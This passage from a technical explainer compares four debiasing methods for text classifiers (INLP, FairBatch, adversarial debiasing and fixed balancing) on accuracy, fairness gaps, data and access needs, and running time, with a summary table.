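Where the methods are this close in accuracy and fairness, developers may choose between them based on practical requirements. All three methods need validation data with attribute labels, because developers have to measure fairness to choose a setting. None of them needs an attribute label to classify a new text.

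The running times below come from the 2021 experiments of Han and colleagues, in which ordinary training took 35 seconds on Moji and 16 minutes on Bios. Han and colleagues did not time FairBatch, so its figure comes from the tabular experiments of Roh and colleagues. Each time is for a single setting, which is somewhat unfair to INLP because one long run produces a projection for every number of rounds, and only the last layer has to be retrained for each. The other methods have to be retrained from scratch for every value of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$.

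Developers can also combine methods. In 2021 Han and colleagues applied INLP to a classifier that they had already trained with fixed reweighting. On Moji, the TPR gap was 15.7 points, compared with 33.8 for INLP alone and 21.5 for reweighting alone. Accuracy was 72.3%, between the 68.5% of INLP and the 74.0% of reweighting. This combination needs everything in both the INLP and the fixed-balancing columns:

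| | INLP | FairBatch | Adversarial debiasing | Fixed balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels for training | Texts used to fit the projection | All training texts | A subset can be enough (10% on Moji) | All training texts |
| Retraining | Last layer only | Classifier, with a new sampler | Classifier, together with a discriminator | Classifier, on balanced data |
| Access to the encoder | Its output vectors | Its output vectors, or the encoder itself if it is to be trained | Gradients through every layer that should change | Same as FairBatch |
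| Main setting to tune | Number of rounds | Step size $\alpha$ | Weight $\lambda$ | None, once the form of balancing is fixed |
| Time relative to ordinary training | 14 times on Moji, 6.3 on Bios | About 1.5 times per batch on tabular data | 36 times on Moji, 1.3 on Bios | 0.8 times on Moji, 0.7 on Bios |
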